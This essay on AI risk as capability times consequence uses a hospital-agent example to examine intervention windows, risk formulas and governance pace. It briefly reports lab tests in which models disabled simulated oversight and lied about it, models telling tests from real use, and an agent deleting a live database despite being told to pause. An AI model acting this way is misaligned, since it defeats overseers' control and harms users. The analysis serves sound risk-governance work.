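# AI risk as capability times consequence, and whether governance must keep pace with faster systems

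## What the claim says and which terms it uses

"Capability multiplied by consequence" is shorthand for the risk from artificial intelligence (AI). Capability is what a system can do, and consequence is what follows when it acts. The phrase condenses a family of formulas from risk analysis. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), for example, Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

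The claim is that risk from AI grows with the product of capability and consequence, so governance must keep up with systems that act faster than their overseers. Governance here means the laws, regulators, company rules and human supervisors that constrain AI systems.

Multiplying capability by consequence gives the size of a risk, but that product does not include time. The conclusion that governance must therefore keep pace with faster systems needs a further premise about how long people have to act before the damage is done, and how long they take to act.

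### One agent in two settings

A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that writes software, runs it, reads the result and continues without a person approving each step. Its developers might first run it in a sealed test environment with no internet connection, invented patient files and a full reset after every trial. A hospital might then, with the model unchanged, give the agent write access to its real patient records so that it can merge duplicate entries.

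Capability is what the agent can do when it tries, whether or not it is inclined or permitted to. If it can write a script that alters ten thousand files in a minute, it has that capability in both the test environment and the hospital.

Consequence is the size and reversibility of the effects when the agent acts. If a script wipes every allergy note in the test environment, the developers can undo the damage with one reset. In the hospital, the same script could lead a nurse to give penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it, and restoring the file from a backup would not undo the harm to the patient. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) drew a similar distinction after a meeting on risk tiers, concluding that quantitative modelling helps people understand what risk a system actually poses, beyond the fact that a harmful capability exists.

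Much of the difference between the two settings comes from exposure, meaning the people, systems and assets that an action can reach. The agent can reach no patients from the test environment but everyone with a file once it runs in the hospital. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines exposure from the side of the party at risk, as the extent to which an actor's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI systems. It separates this from sensitivity, the extent to which the actor would suffer if the hazard materialised. The distinction is useful because a billing office and an intensive care ward may depend equally on the same records, yet an hour of wrong data does far more harm on the ward.

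Propensity is how likely the agent is to take a harmful action that it is able to take. The two-factor product leaves it out, and evidence of capability is a poor substitute for it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research, describes laboratory tests in which models were given a goal and told to achieve it "at all costs". Some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. The tests show that models can behave this way when given a rather extreme instruction, but they don't measure how often an agent would do so when asked to tidy up patient files. A clean record in the sealed environment doesn't settle the question either, because models have become better at telling tests from real use.

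For the most severe scenarios, in which people lose control of a system and cannot regain it, Bengio and colleagues look for a combination of sufficient capability, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. They describe the environment by its criticality (how important the affected processes are), its access (the channels and resources through which the system can affect the world) and its permissions (what the system is authorised to do). The hospital cannot make its records less critical to patient care, but in an afternoon it can cut the agent's connection to the pharmacy system and change the agent's permissions from "write" to "read". These changes reduce the risk even though the agent is as capable as before.

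### Three ways to outrun an overseer

A speed advantage is a system's lead over its overseers. It can come from faster action, from many copies acting at once, or from a stronger system arriving before the rules adjust, and each of these strains a different institution. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, distinguishes several versions of the worry, including AI systems that act much faster than the human activity they replace and new AI systems that arrive much faster than earlier technologies of similar impact. In the title, "x-risk" means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.

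Faster action makes the operator's job harder. In the example, the operator is the hospital's own technical staff. If the agent alters ten thousand records in a minute and a person needs thirty seconds to check each change, reviewing that minute of work takes the person about 83 hours. AI Impacts compares the problem to a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance the car travels before the driver touches the brake. Even perfect brakes would not shorten that part. The agent can also get faster without a new model if someone gives it more computing power.

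Many copies of an agent strain the regulator's staff even when no single copy is fast. If four hundred hospitals install the agent and a fault in the shared model appears in all of them in the same week, each hospital has its own technicians, but the national regulator's one team of investigators has four hundred cases instead of one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter *AI Act Documents* reproduces, illustrates the work in each case. Companies that sign it must document the chain of events, the resulting harm and the root cause. They can add similar incidents to the report on the first one, which reduces paperwork, but somebody still has to establish that the incidents are similar.

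The faster AI systems are replaced, the harder it is for legislatures to keep up. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can carry out on their own has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 in "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026). Even at the slower rate, if a statute took two years to go from first draft to taking effect, agents would by then be able to handle tasks about eleven times as long as when drafting began. Task length measures capability, so the harm would not necessarily be eleven times as large. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, that if little calendar time separates the first serious warning signs from highly capable systems, the evidence in those warnings has less time to influence research and decisions.

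"Governance must keep up" therefore covers at least three demands, and meeting one does not necessarily meet the others. Hiring more inspectors would not help a technician follow ten thousand edits, and capping the agent's editing speed would not help the legislature catch up.

### Control before harm and control after it

Retrospective governance is control that begins after harm occurs. For example, the patient's family sues the hospital, the regulator investigates and fines the developer, and the health ministry writes a rule about agents and patient records. Anticipatory governance is control that applies before harm occurs, through licensing, testing before release or limits on access. For instance, the hospital might limit the agent to read-only access until it passes a set of trials.

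One form of anticipatory governance is the if-then commitment, which Karnofsky (2024) discusses for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A developer or government commits in advance that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, even if that means delaying deployment. This condition is called a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which stronger safeguards are required.

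A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever the system's measured ability. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give an example in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider this the more principled approach because it states directly how much risk is too much. In the hospital, a capability threshold might require that any agent able to break through the record system's login runs without a network connection. A risk threshold might require that the yearly chance of the agent's edits injuring a patient stays below one in a hundred thousand. Testers can check the agent against the login rule in the sealed environment, but checking it against the injury limit requires an estimate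 of what happens on the wards, which is harder to obtain.

An automatic limit is a rule that people set in advance and that software enforces at the speed of the system it constrains. For example, the hospital's database could accept at most fifty changes an hour until a staff member approves more. People can take their time choosing the limit, and nobody has to be present when the software enforces it.

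Many real arrangements combine control before harm with control after it. The EU code of practice requires signatories to assess and mitigate serious risks from their models and to report serious incidents. An initial report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for serious harm to a person's health. The count starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be well after the event. These deadlines are sensible for investigating an incident or preventing a second one, but on a hospital ward the first incident would be over long before the report arrived.

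### The missing premise

Whether anyone can stop a particular harm depends on two lengths of time. The intervention window runs from the first detectable sign of a harmful action to the point at which its damage can no longer be prevented. Response time is what the overseers need to detect the action, trace its source, decide what to do and stop it. Write W for the window and R for the response time:

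R = time to detect + time to trace + time to decide + time to stop

Overseers can prevent the damage, or what remains of it, if R is shorter than W. If R is longer, only retrospective governance is possible, unless a control was already in place when the system acted.

Suppose the agent starts deleting allergy notes at 9 a.m. while merging duplicate files, and the audit log shows the first deletion immediately. Nurses hand out the day's drugs at 3 p.m., so W is six hours. A pharmacist notices a missing note after two hours. The technicians then need an hour to trace the fault to the agent, half an hour to agree on what to do, and half an hour to halt the agent and restore the files. R is therefore four hours, and no patient is harmed.

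If the agent's capability doubles, on whatever scale is used, and the number of patients at risk also doubles, the product is four times as large. W is still six hours and R is still four, so the same pharmacist and technicians are still fast enough. If instead the agent and the number of patients stay as they were, but an automatic cabinet reads the records and releases the drugs at ten, the product does not change, because just as many patients would suffer just as badly if nobody stepped in. But W is now one hour and R is still four, so the staff are three hours too late.

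So governance may need to be fast even when the product is small, and may not need to be when it is large. The sealed test environment is the limiting case. The agent there may work thousands of times faster than the people who supervise it, but nobody needs to keep up with it because a reset undoes whatever it has done. The EU code of practice's list of characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk also has separate entries for risks that increase with a model's capabilities, risks that can materialise fast enough to outpace mitigations, and risks that are difficult or impossible to reverse.

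Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reach a similar result by comparing rates of growth. They write the gap between the capabilities of AI systems and society's capacity to control them as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where t is time. If capability grows faster than control, G widens. It is tempting to conclude that control is failing, but they point out that existing safeguards may still have an adequate margin, and that a gap which stays constant may already be unsafe. (They also warn that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so that G is a way of organising the question and nobody can simply measure it.) On this account, keeping pace is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

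The claim therefore needs to assume, roughly, that in the cases that matter, AI systems shrink the intervention window below the response time overseers can achieve, and that the resulting harm is too grave or too permanent to put right afterwards. This is an empirical premise, which could hold for hospital drug cabinets but not for billing software. AI Impacts records the objection that AI will probably also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. In the drug-cabinet case, monitoring software that flagged the first missing note within a minute would cut R from four hours to about two. That would still be an hour too slow, because people do the tracing and the deciding.

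Even if the premise is true, it does not follow that human institutions must move at machine speed. Before the agent acts, the hospital could slow it down, withdraw its write access, install an automatic limit, or put a delay between the records and the drug cabinet.

### Three views on pace

People disagree about what should follow. Some think that either governance must keep pace with AI systems or AI development must slow. Others think automatic limits can match the systems' speed, so people need only set those limits well. A third group thinks governance does not need to match that speed, because slower institutions can still contain the harm through access controls, liability and gradual adaptation.

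They differ on three questions. The first is whether greater capability brings greater consequences, or whether access and setting can limit the consequences as capability grows. If they can, the case for slowing development is much weaker. The second is under what conditions governance after the harm fails. Anyone who would let institutions take their time has to show that those conditions are rare, or that control before the harm covers them. The third is how actual response times compare with intervention windows. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The Federation of American Scientists briefing turns this into two questions for the advocate of any policy, which are what evidence would change their mind and whether they expect it to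 arrive before the chance to act has passed.

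## What the multiplication means and where it breaks down

Engineers, scholars of arms races and counter-terrorism planners all multiplied factors to estimate danger before anyone multiplied capability by consequence for AI. They chose different factors, and which dangers a formula captures depends on that choice.

### Relatives of the formula

The most familiar version multiplies probability by severity. If a hospital's agent has a 1 in 100 chance each year of corrupting the pharmacy records, and fixing them would cost €500,000, the expected loss is €5,000 a year. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page), but doesn't require anyone to multiply the two. A regulator can therefore worry more about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a thousand deaths than about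 a 1 in 100 chance of one death, even though both come to 0.01 expected deaths.

Neither quantity is a capability. The Act includes capability in its definition of systemic risk, a category for the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain (roughly, the companies that build on a model and their customers). The impact can come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is as close as the Act comes to capability times consequence. It works like multiplying ones and zeros, because a risk that fails any one condition falls outside the category.

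The name "high-impact capabilities" is a little misleading, though. The Act defines them as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition depends on how a model compares with the frontier, so applying it doesn't require measuring impact. Under a literal reading, a model could stop meeting the definition because its rivals improved, even though it could still do just as much harm.

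US homeland security and intelligence agencies commonly use three factors:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (May 2026) applies this formula to AI. Threat covers the actors, intentions and capabilities that could lead to harm. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that expose a target to the threat, and consequence is the resulting harm. For a hospital, the threat might be an extortion gang, the vulnerability an unpatched login page, and the consequence a ward of patients whose records have disappeared.

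The Federation of American Scientists breaks threat down further, into intent times capability, so capability is only part of one factor here. The political scientist J. David Singer published a version of that formula in a 1958 article on armaments and tension between states. He wrote the threat one state perceives in another as its estimate of the other's capability times its estimate of the other's intent. Both factors are estimates because Singer was describing what governments believe about each other, and those beliefs may be wrong.

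Combining the two formulas gives intent × capability × vulnerability × consequence. Removing intent and vulnerability leaves "capability times consequence". Vulnerability is fairly easy to put back, as part of the setting that determines the consequence, but intent is harder to place.

### What goes missing with intent

Leaving intent out has the large advantage of counting accidents. An agent that wipes patients' allergy notes while tidying up files intends no harm, so Singer's formula sets the threat at zero even though the patients are in danger. Sienicki and Sienicki list several routes to dangerous behaviour that require no malevolence from the machine, including badly specified objectives, unexpected generalisation and unsafe institutional incentives.

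Capability is also easier to observe than intent. A tester can set an agent a task and see whether it succeeds, but has to infer its intent from behaviour, and that intent can change quickly. Users of a general-purpose model also have intentions of their own, so the same model may serve both a nurse and a fraudster.

The cost is easiest to see by writing expected harm as a chain:

Expected harm per task = chance of a harmful attempt × chance that it succeeds × damage if it does

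Capability mostly affects the second term. Dropping the first term is equivalent to setting it to one, which assumes the system will certainly attempt harm. Suppose two equally skilled agents work in the same hospital, but one attempts something harmful in one of every thousand tasks and the other in one of every million. Capability times consequence is the same for both, but the expected harm differs by a factor of a thousand.

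The Federation of American Scientists points out that a system that helps defenders find weaknesses in software may also help attackers exploit them faster. Without intent in the formula, a hospital's security team and an extortion gang running the same model against the same network would pose the same risk. The formula would also leave out some useful remedies. Deterring criminals, screening customers and training a model out of harmful tendencies all aim to reduce the chance of an attempt, without needing to change what the model can do.

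For AI, the missing factor splits into the user's purpose and the system's own propensity. Sienicki and Sienicki give them separate variables because a system may follow a malicious instruction accurately or depart from a harmless one, and the remedies differ. For example, checking a customer's identity may stop a fraudster but does nothing about an agent that misreads its task.

Propensity is currently hard to quantify because laboratory tests show that a model can misbehave but not how often it would in ordinary use. Developers mostly avoid the problem. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes current practice as comparing test results with capability thresholds, which estimates what a model can do but not the actual risk. This is defensible as a worst-case screen, since assuming that an attempt is certain can only raise the risk estimate, but it is a poor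 way to choose between two models of similar capability.

### The case for multiplying

Unlike addition, multiplication gives a risk of zero when a system can do nothing or when nothing follows from what it does. On scales from 0 to 10, a brilliant agent in a sealed test environment might score 10 for capability and 0 for consequence, while a middling agent on a hospital ward scores 5 for each. Adding gives 10 for both agents. Multiplying gives 0 for the sealed agent and 25 for the one on the ward, which is much closer to a sensible person's judgment.

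Because risk is the product of capability and consequence, cutting either by the same percentage reduces risk equally, so a safety officer can choose whichever is easier to cut. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes an incident from July 2025 in which an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database, although the user had asked it to pause code changes. The platform responded with safeguards that included separating development databases from live ones, which limited the damage the agent's mistakes could do without making it less capable.

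The Federation of American Scientists makes the same point with older dangers. Vaccination campaigns cut the risk from polio by making populations less vulnerable and reducing the effective threat, even though the virus still exists. During and after the Cold War, hotlines between capitals made it less likely that one side would misread the other, while treaties such as New START limited arsenals and so the damage a war could do. These measures lowered risk without having to bring any factor to zero.

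The zero rule causes trouble when someone mistakes a small number for a zero, or includes a factor that the harm does not require. Sienicki and Sienicki reject a universal product of capability, autonomy, access and similar properties because a zero for any one of them would make the whole score zero. But a chatbot with no access to outside systems can still cause harm through a person who follows its advice. A single action can have lasting effects even if the system stops running a second later. A criminal can do a great deal of damage using a tool with almost no autonomy.

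They instead propose a separate function for each route to catastrophe. The function for autonomous misalignment includes autonomy, persistence and strategic competence, whereas the one for misuse includes only capability, access, the severity of the misuse and the weakness of safeguards. They leave the shape of each function open, which is honest because nobody has the data to determine it, but this means their framework cannot rank two risks either.

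### When the factors move together

Suppose an inspector wants the average risk across many hospitals. The capability of each hospital's agent is either 1 or 9, with equal chance, and so is the consequence if the agent goes wrong. Each factor averages 5, and multiplying the averages gives 25. This is the correct average risk only if capability and consequence are uncorrelated across the hospitals.

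| Capability | Consequence | Product | Share of hospitals if independent | Share if they rise together | Share if they move in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Average product** | | | **25** | **41** | **9** |

If capability and consequence are independent, all four pairings are equally common and the average product is 25. If the strongest agents are always used in the most sensitive places, half the hospitals score 81 and half score 1, for an average of 41. An inspector who multiplied the averages would then miss about two-fifths of the risk. In general, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. Here the average product is 25 + 16r, where r is the correlation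 between the factors and runs from −1 to 1.

The correlation could be positive or negative. Hospitals that can afford the best agent may also connect it to the most systems, which would raise r. A rule that kept the strongest agents away from drug cabinets would lower r, and at r = −1 the average product is only 9. So a policy can reduce the total risk by changing which agents go where, without making any agent weaker or any ward safer.

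In a 2008 article, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula for terrorist attacks has basic flaws, including its failure to adjust for correlations between the factors. AI gives reason to expect such correlations because, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, it may affect all three factors at once. It can make attackers more capable, add opaque and complicated systems in which weaknesses go unnoticed, and worsen the consequences by shortening the time available to respond. The federation calls the formula a heuristic and warns against treating it as a literal equation.

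Correlation causes fewer problems for addition than for multiplication. Sienicki and Sienicki show that expected losses in different domains can be summed, whether or not the domains depend on each other, provided that the estimates include the domains' effects on each other and count no loss twice. If a power grid and a hospital each lose either 1 or 9 with equal chance, the expected total is 10 whether the losses are independent or always coincide. But the chance that both lose 9 on the same day is a quarter if the losses are independent and a half if they always coincide. The expected total doesn't show this difference, which a government would want to know when planning its emergency services.

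### Counting capability more than once

The product also treats capability as a single factor, when it may be at work in several places. Imagine a fraud agent that makes 100 attempts a month, succeeds in 1 out of 10 and takes €1,000 each time. The monthly loss is

100 × 0.1 × €1,000 = €10,000

Now suppose the agent becomes twice as capable, and that attempts, success rate and takings all rise in proportion:

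200 × 0.2 × €2,000 = €80,000

Doubling capability has multiplied the loss by eight, because the loss is proportional to the cube of capability. Someone who doubled capability but held the consequence fixed would have predicted a loss of €20,000.

An analyst can just as easily make the opposite error and count the same improvement twice. The €80,000 already reflects the better agent, so doubling it to €160,000 because capability has doubled would count that improvement again. To avoid this, anyone using the formula has to state whether "consequence" means the damage from one successful action or the total damage from a system at its present level of skill. If it means the total, capability should not be a separate factor.

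The cube rule fails once the success rate can no longer double. After three doublings from the starting point, the fraud agent makes 800 attempts a month, succeeds in 80% of them and takes €8,000 each time, for a loss of €5.12 million. A fourth doubling can raise the success rate only to 100%, so the loss grows fivefold instead of eightfold, to €25.6 million. Each doubling after that multiplies the loss by four, though in practice the agent would presumably run short of victims first.

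The three terms also need not rise together. If a hospital agent worked twice as fast but made half as many mistakes per file, it would make the same number of mistakes per hour, so greater capability would leave the risk of that kind of accident unchanged. The eightfold figure follows if the three terms rise in proportion. We need evidence about particular harms to tell whether they do, and the answer for fraud may not apply to accidents.

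### Scores that aren't quantities

Many organisations don't have probabilities or euros to multiply, so they rate each factor from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. This works only if a rating of 4 means twice as much as a rating of 2. Often each step on the scale stands for a tenfold increase instead, as in this example:

| Score | Yearly chance of the event | Damage if it happens |
|---|---|---|
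| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | €10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | €100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | €1 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | €10 million |
| 5 | 1 in 10 | €100 million |

A risk that scores 3 for chance and 2 for damage has a product of 6, while one that scores 5 for chance and 1 for damage has a product of 5, so the first looks worse. But the first risk's expected loss is 1/1,000 × €100,000, or €100 a year, which is a tenth of the second's, at 1/10 × €10,000, or €1,000 a year.

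On a tenfold scale the scores are logarithms, which count how many times to multiply by ten. Multiplying the underlying quantities is therefore the same as adding the scores. The sums are 5 and 6, which puts the two risks in the right order. An organisation that already uses such a scale can correct its rankings by adding the scores instead of multiplying them.

Multiplying scores systematically overrates risks that are middling on both counts and underrates lopsided ones, including rare catastrophes, a bias that is unfortunate for AI. Scores of (5,1), (3,3) and (1,5) all represent an expected loss of €1,000 a year, but their products are 5, 9 and 5. A committee that ranked the three risks by product and had money for only one would choose the middling risk over the €100 million disaster.

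### What the critics would use instead

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick objected to the product in "On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (1981), a founding article of modern risk analysis. They argued that multiplying probability by consequence equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They instead defined risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. The analyst keeps the whole set rather than reducing it to one number.

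A hospital's list might have three entries. The agent merges the wrong patients' files 20 times a year, at €500 a time. Once in ten years it causes a day's outage that costs €100,000. Each year there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that it changes doses across a whole ward, causing harm that an insurer would price at €100 million. Each entry has an expected cost of €10,000 a year, so all three are equal when only the product is compared, but the list shows that they need different remedies. A clerk can correct the merged files, a spare server can cover the outage, and the hospital should probably never give the agent the permission that makes the third possible.

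A list of scenarios covers only those somebody has thought of, so Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding a catch-all entry for the rest. The likelihood of that entry is hard to estimate, and for a new kind of AI system the entry might well outweigh everything else on the list.

Cox's deeper complaint was that attackers react to defences. Suppose a gang is equally likely to attack either of two databases, and each attack would succeed with probability 0.4 and cost €1 million. The formula gives each database a risk of 0.5 × 0.4 × €1 million = €200,000, or €400,000 in total. The owner then strengthens the first database, cutting an attack's chance of success there to 0.1. The formula now gives that database a risk of €50,000, and the total falls to €250,000. But if the gang notices, it will always attack the second database, and the expected loss will be 1 × 0.4 × €1 million = €400,000, the same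 as before. Cox favoured models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses the defence that leaves the attacker worst off.

Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies react to regulators in much the same way. In Paz's account, regulating by likelihood and severity assumes that harms can be listed in advance, that causes are stable and that a rule does not change the system it applies to. But a company may split up or relabel a product until it falls outside the high-risk category, and the harm then moves to where fewer people are looking. Paz recommends simulating a rule's effects before adopting it and revising it as companies adapt.

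The comparison with Cox suggests that Paz goes too far in claiming that no refinement of risk assessment can fix this. Adding the other side's reaction to the model is a refinement, and it gives the right answer in the two-database example, but it requires some knowledge of what the other side wants. It is reasonable to assume we have that knowledge about an extortion gang, but less so about an AI system whose propensities are poorly understood. Ordinary accidents involve no other side, so Kaplan and Garrick's list is enough for them.

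Sienicki and Sienicki, for all their objections, keep one product. They separate the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, p, from the probability Q that humanity would then avoid every permanent loss they consider (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment). The chance of a catastrophe that comes with such a loss is

p × (1 − Q)

This does not require the factors to be independent, because Q is defined as a probability given that the catastrophe has occurred, so it already accounts for any correlation. The same approach fixes the hospital example. The inspector could have split the hospitals into those with strong agents and those with weak ones, multiplied each group's share of hospitals by its agents' capability and its average consequence, and added the two results. If capability and consequence rise together, that gives 1/2 × 9 × 9 + 1/2 × 1 × 1 = 41,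 the correct average. Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for permanent losses that occur without a catastrophe, for instance if people gradually hand over so many decisions that they can never take them back.

Watching only one factor can mislead even when the product is correct. Suppose p is 10%, made up of 8 points of recoverable catastrophe and 2 points of permanent loss, so Q is 80%. A new safeguard removes 6 of the recoverable points and 1 of the permanent ones. Now p is 3% and Q is about 67%. The drop in Q looks like a loss of resilience, but the risk of permanent loss has halved, from 2% to 1%.

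### A gap instead of a product

Capability times consequence measures how much is at stake, while the capability-control gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), measures whether the people in charge can manage it. Control here means the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI systems do. Sienicki and Sienicki exclude recovery after a catastrophe from control and account for it with Q instead.

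The gap between capability and control is useful only alongside a threshold, called G_crit, at which control stops being adequate for a specified kind of behaviour. Suppose capability and control could be measured on a common scale, and were 40 and 55 one year and 60 and 65 the next. The gap has risen from −15 to −5, but if G_crit is 0, control is still adequate. If they were instead 70 and 60, then 80 and 70, the gap would have stayed at 10, so control would have kept pace with capability but been inadequate throughout.

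Probability and euros can be multiplied despite their different units, but subtraction requires a common scale, which capability and control lack. Sienicki and Sienicki also doubt that one boundary would work for every domain, since strength in one safeguard cannot always make up for the failure of another. A hospital with excellent monitoring but no way to switch the agent off might have a respectable average score across its safeguards and still have no control over the agent.

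Their treatment of speed is more practical. They compare the time between significant changes to deployed systems with the time needed to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. If a developer updates an agent every four months and a proper review takes six, the reviewers are always behind. That doesn't show that the gap is widening. The update may be small, existing restrictions may already cover it, or the hospital may delay installing it until the review is finished. The danger comes when significant changes go live before anyone has assessed or constrained them, which depends on how a particular developer and its customers work.

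### Where time enters

None of these formulas has a separate term for time. The Federation of American Scientists includes time in consequence, reasoning that faster events leave less room to verify, coordinate and intervene, and so cause greater harm. That is reasonable, but it hides whether a harm is large because it reaches many people or because nobody could stop it in time. More staff on call might prevent much of the second kind of harm while doing little about the first.

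The European Parliament's negotiating text for the AI Act, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, included a time element. It defined a "significant risk" by its severity, intensity, probability, the duration of its effects, and whom it could affect. The final Act's list of definitions does not include the term. Duration would have measured how long the harm lasts, not how long people have to prevent it. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes permanence only for critical infrastructure, where a disruption must be both serious and irreversible to qualify.

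Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, dealt with speed and reversibility more directly. The code is voluntary and, according to *AI Act Documents*, this chapter covers only the providers of the most advanced models. The chapter lists capability, speed and reversibility as separate risk characteristics, so a low value for one cannot cancel a high value for another, as it could if they were multiplied. For example, a harm that nobody can undo still counts as irreversible even if it is slow.

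The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, gives speed an axis of its own. Its chart sets urgency against potential consequences. Urgency depends on whether harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long the window for intervention is. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether it could be reversed. The combinations lead to four responses:

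| | Local and easily corrected | Widespread or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Rapid response to stop the harm from spreading | Testing before deployment, with ways to take over, roll back or shut down |
| **Less urgent** | Routine management and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |

A wave of voice-cloning fraud would probably belong in the top left, while slow effects on education belong in the bottom right. The World Internet Conference cites an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. Those who had practised mathematics with an AI tool that could give them the answers scored about 17% lower in exams taken without it than students who had not used AI.

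If we rate each axis 1 or 9, as in the hospital example, the fraud scores 9 × 1 and the effect on education scores 1 × 9. Both products are 9, but the fraud requires platforms and banks to act within hours, while the effect on education requires researchers to follow pupils for years. The chart is better than a product here because an agency can use it to decide what to do, not just how much to worry.

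Changes in capability move risks around the chart, although capability is not one of its axes. The World Internet Conference expects that as capabilities spread, dangers so far seen only in controlled tests may appear in real settings. Deeper integration of AI into critical systems may leave less time to intervene, while better safeguards may make some risks manageable by routine means again. It therefore recommends regular reassessment and warns that risks of the same general type can sit in different parts of the chart.

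The chart sets no numerical thresholds, so two agencies could place the same risk in different boxes and neither would be wrong. Its urgency rating also combines factors that can conflict. A failure that has never happened scores low on "harm already occurring", but once it began it might leave only ten minutes to act, and the World Internet Conference does not specify which factor should take priority. The chart also rates the time available to act without comparing it with the time a responder needs. An hour is too short for a hospital whose staff need four hours to trace and stop a fault, but ample for one whose software can halt the agent within a minute.

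## The view that governance must keep pace or AI development must slow

The mathematician Norbert Wiener compared those two lengths of time in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), when the most advanced learning machines played checkers. He accepted that people can in theory criticise whatever a machine does, but doubted that the criticism would come while it still mattered. He gave the example of a driver who can't brake in time, which AI Impacts later used too.

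Much of Wiener's worry was about detection. People steer by feedback, so a way to stop a machine is useless if nobody can tell when it's needed. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients have working muscles but can't stand up because they can't feel where those muscles are. If a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". An off switch shortens only the last of the four parts of response time.

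One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. But the factory isn't especially fast, and the owner had months in which a weekly check of the warehouse would have prevented the bankruptcy. Some losses of control therefore have simple remedies that don't require slowing the machine.

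Wiener proposed two remedies, neither of which requires slower machines. He concluded that our understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance. He added that if we can't interrupt a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

AI Impacts presents the worry as a four-step argument. Advanced AI may bring very rapid changes in AI, in other technologies such as weapons, and in society. Faster change gives people less control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random. Events might move so fast that people play almost no part in them. A future that people play no part in choosing will probably be bad for them.

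The second step is hard to dispute, but the fourth isn't obvious. AI Impacts lists the objections that deliberate steering may not have done much for civilisation's survival so far, and that the argument seems to count against many technologies. The telegraph also made wars and financial panics move faster, and people coped. The argument singles out AI only if there is reason to expect a much larger acceleration this time.

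### Slow laws and compressed decades

Lawyers have raised a similar worry about emerging technologies in general. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) calls it the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant attributed it to laws that assume technology stands still and to institutions that have become slower at revising them. A hospital could face both problems if a records law requires the clinician who changed a file to sign the change. That rule can't sensibly be applied to an AI agent that merges ten thousand files, and the ministry might need two years to amend it. Better drafting would help with the first problem, for example by putting the duty on whoever runs the system, but only a faster ministry would help with the second.

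Legislating earlier can mean legislating before the risks are clear. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discusses this problem in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but couldn't tell how, so a law written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. The company supported transparency laws instead. By mid-2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to regulate AI models as aviation authorities regulate aircraft, with compulsory testing and a government power to block a release. He also thought the policy responses then under way were at least a year behind.

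On this account, lawmakers went from knowing too little to write a good law to needing one in perhaps two years. Amodei says Congress can take several years to act, so the time available to write a good law may have been shorter than the time needed to pass one.

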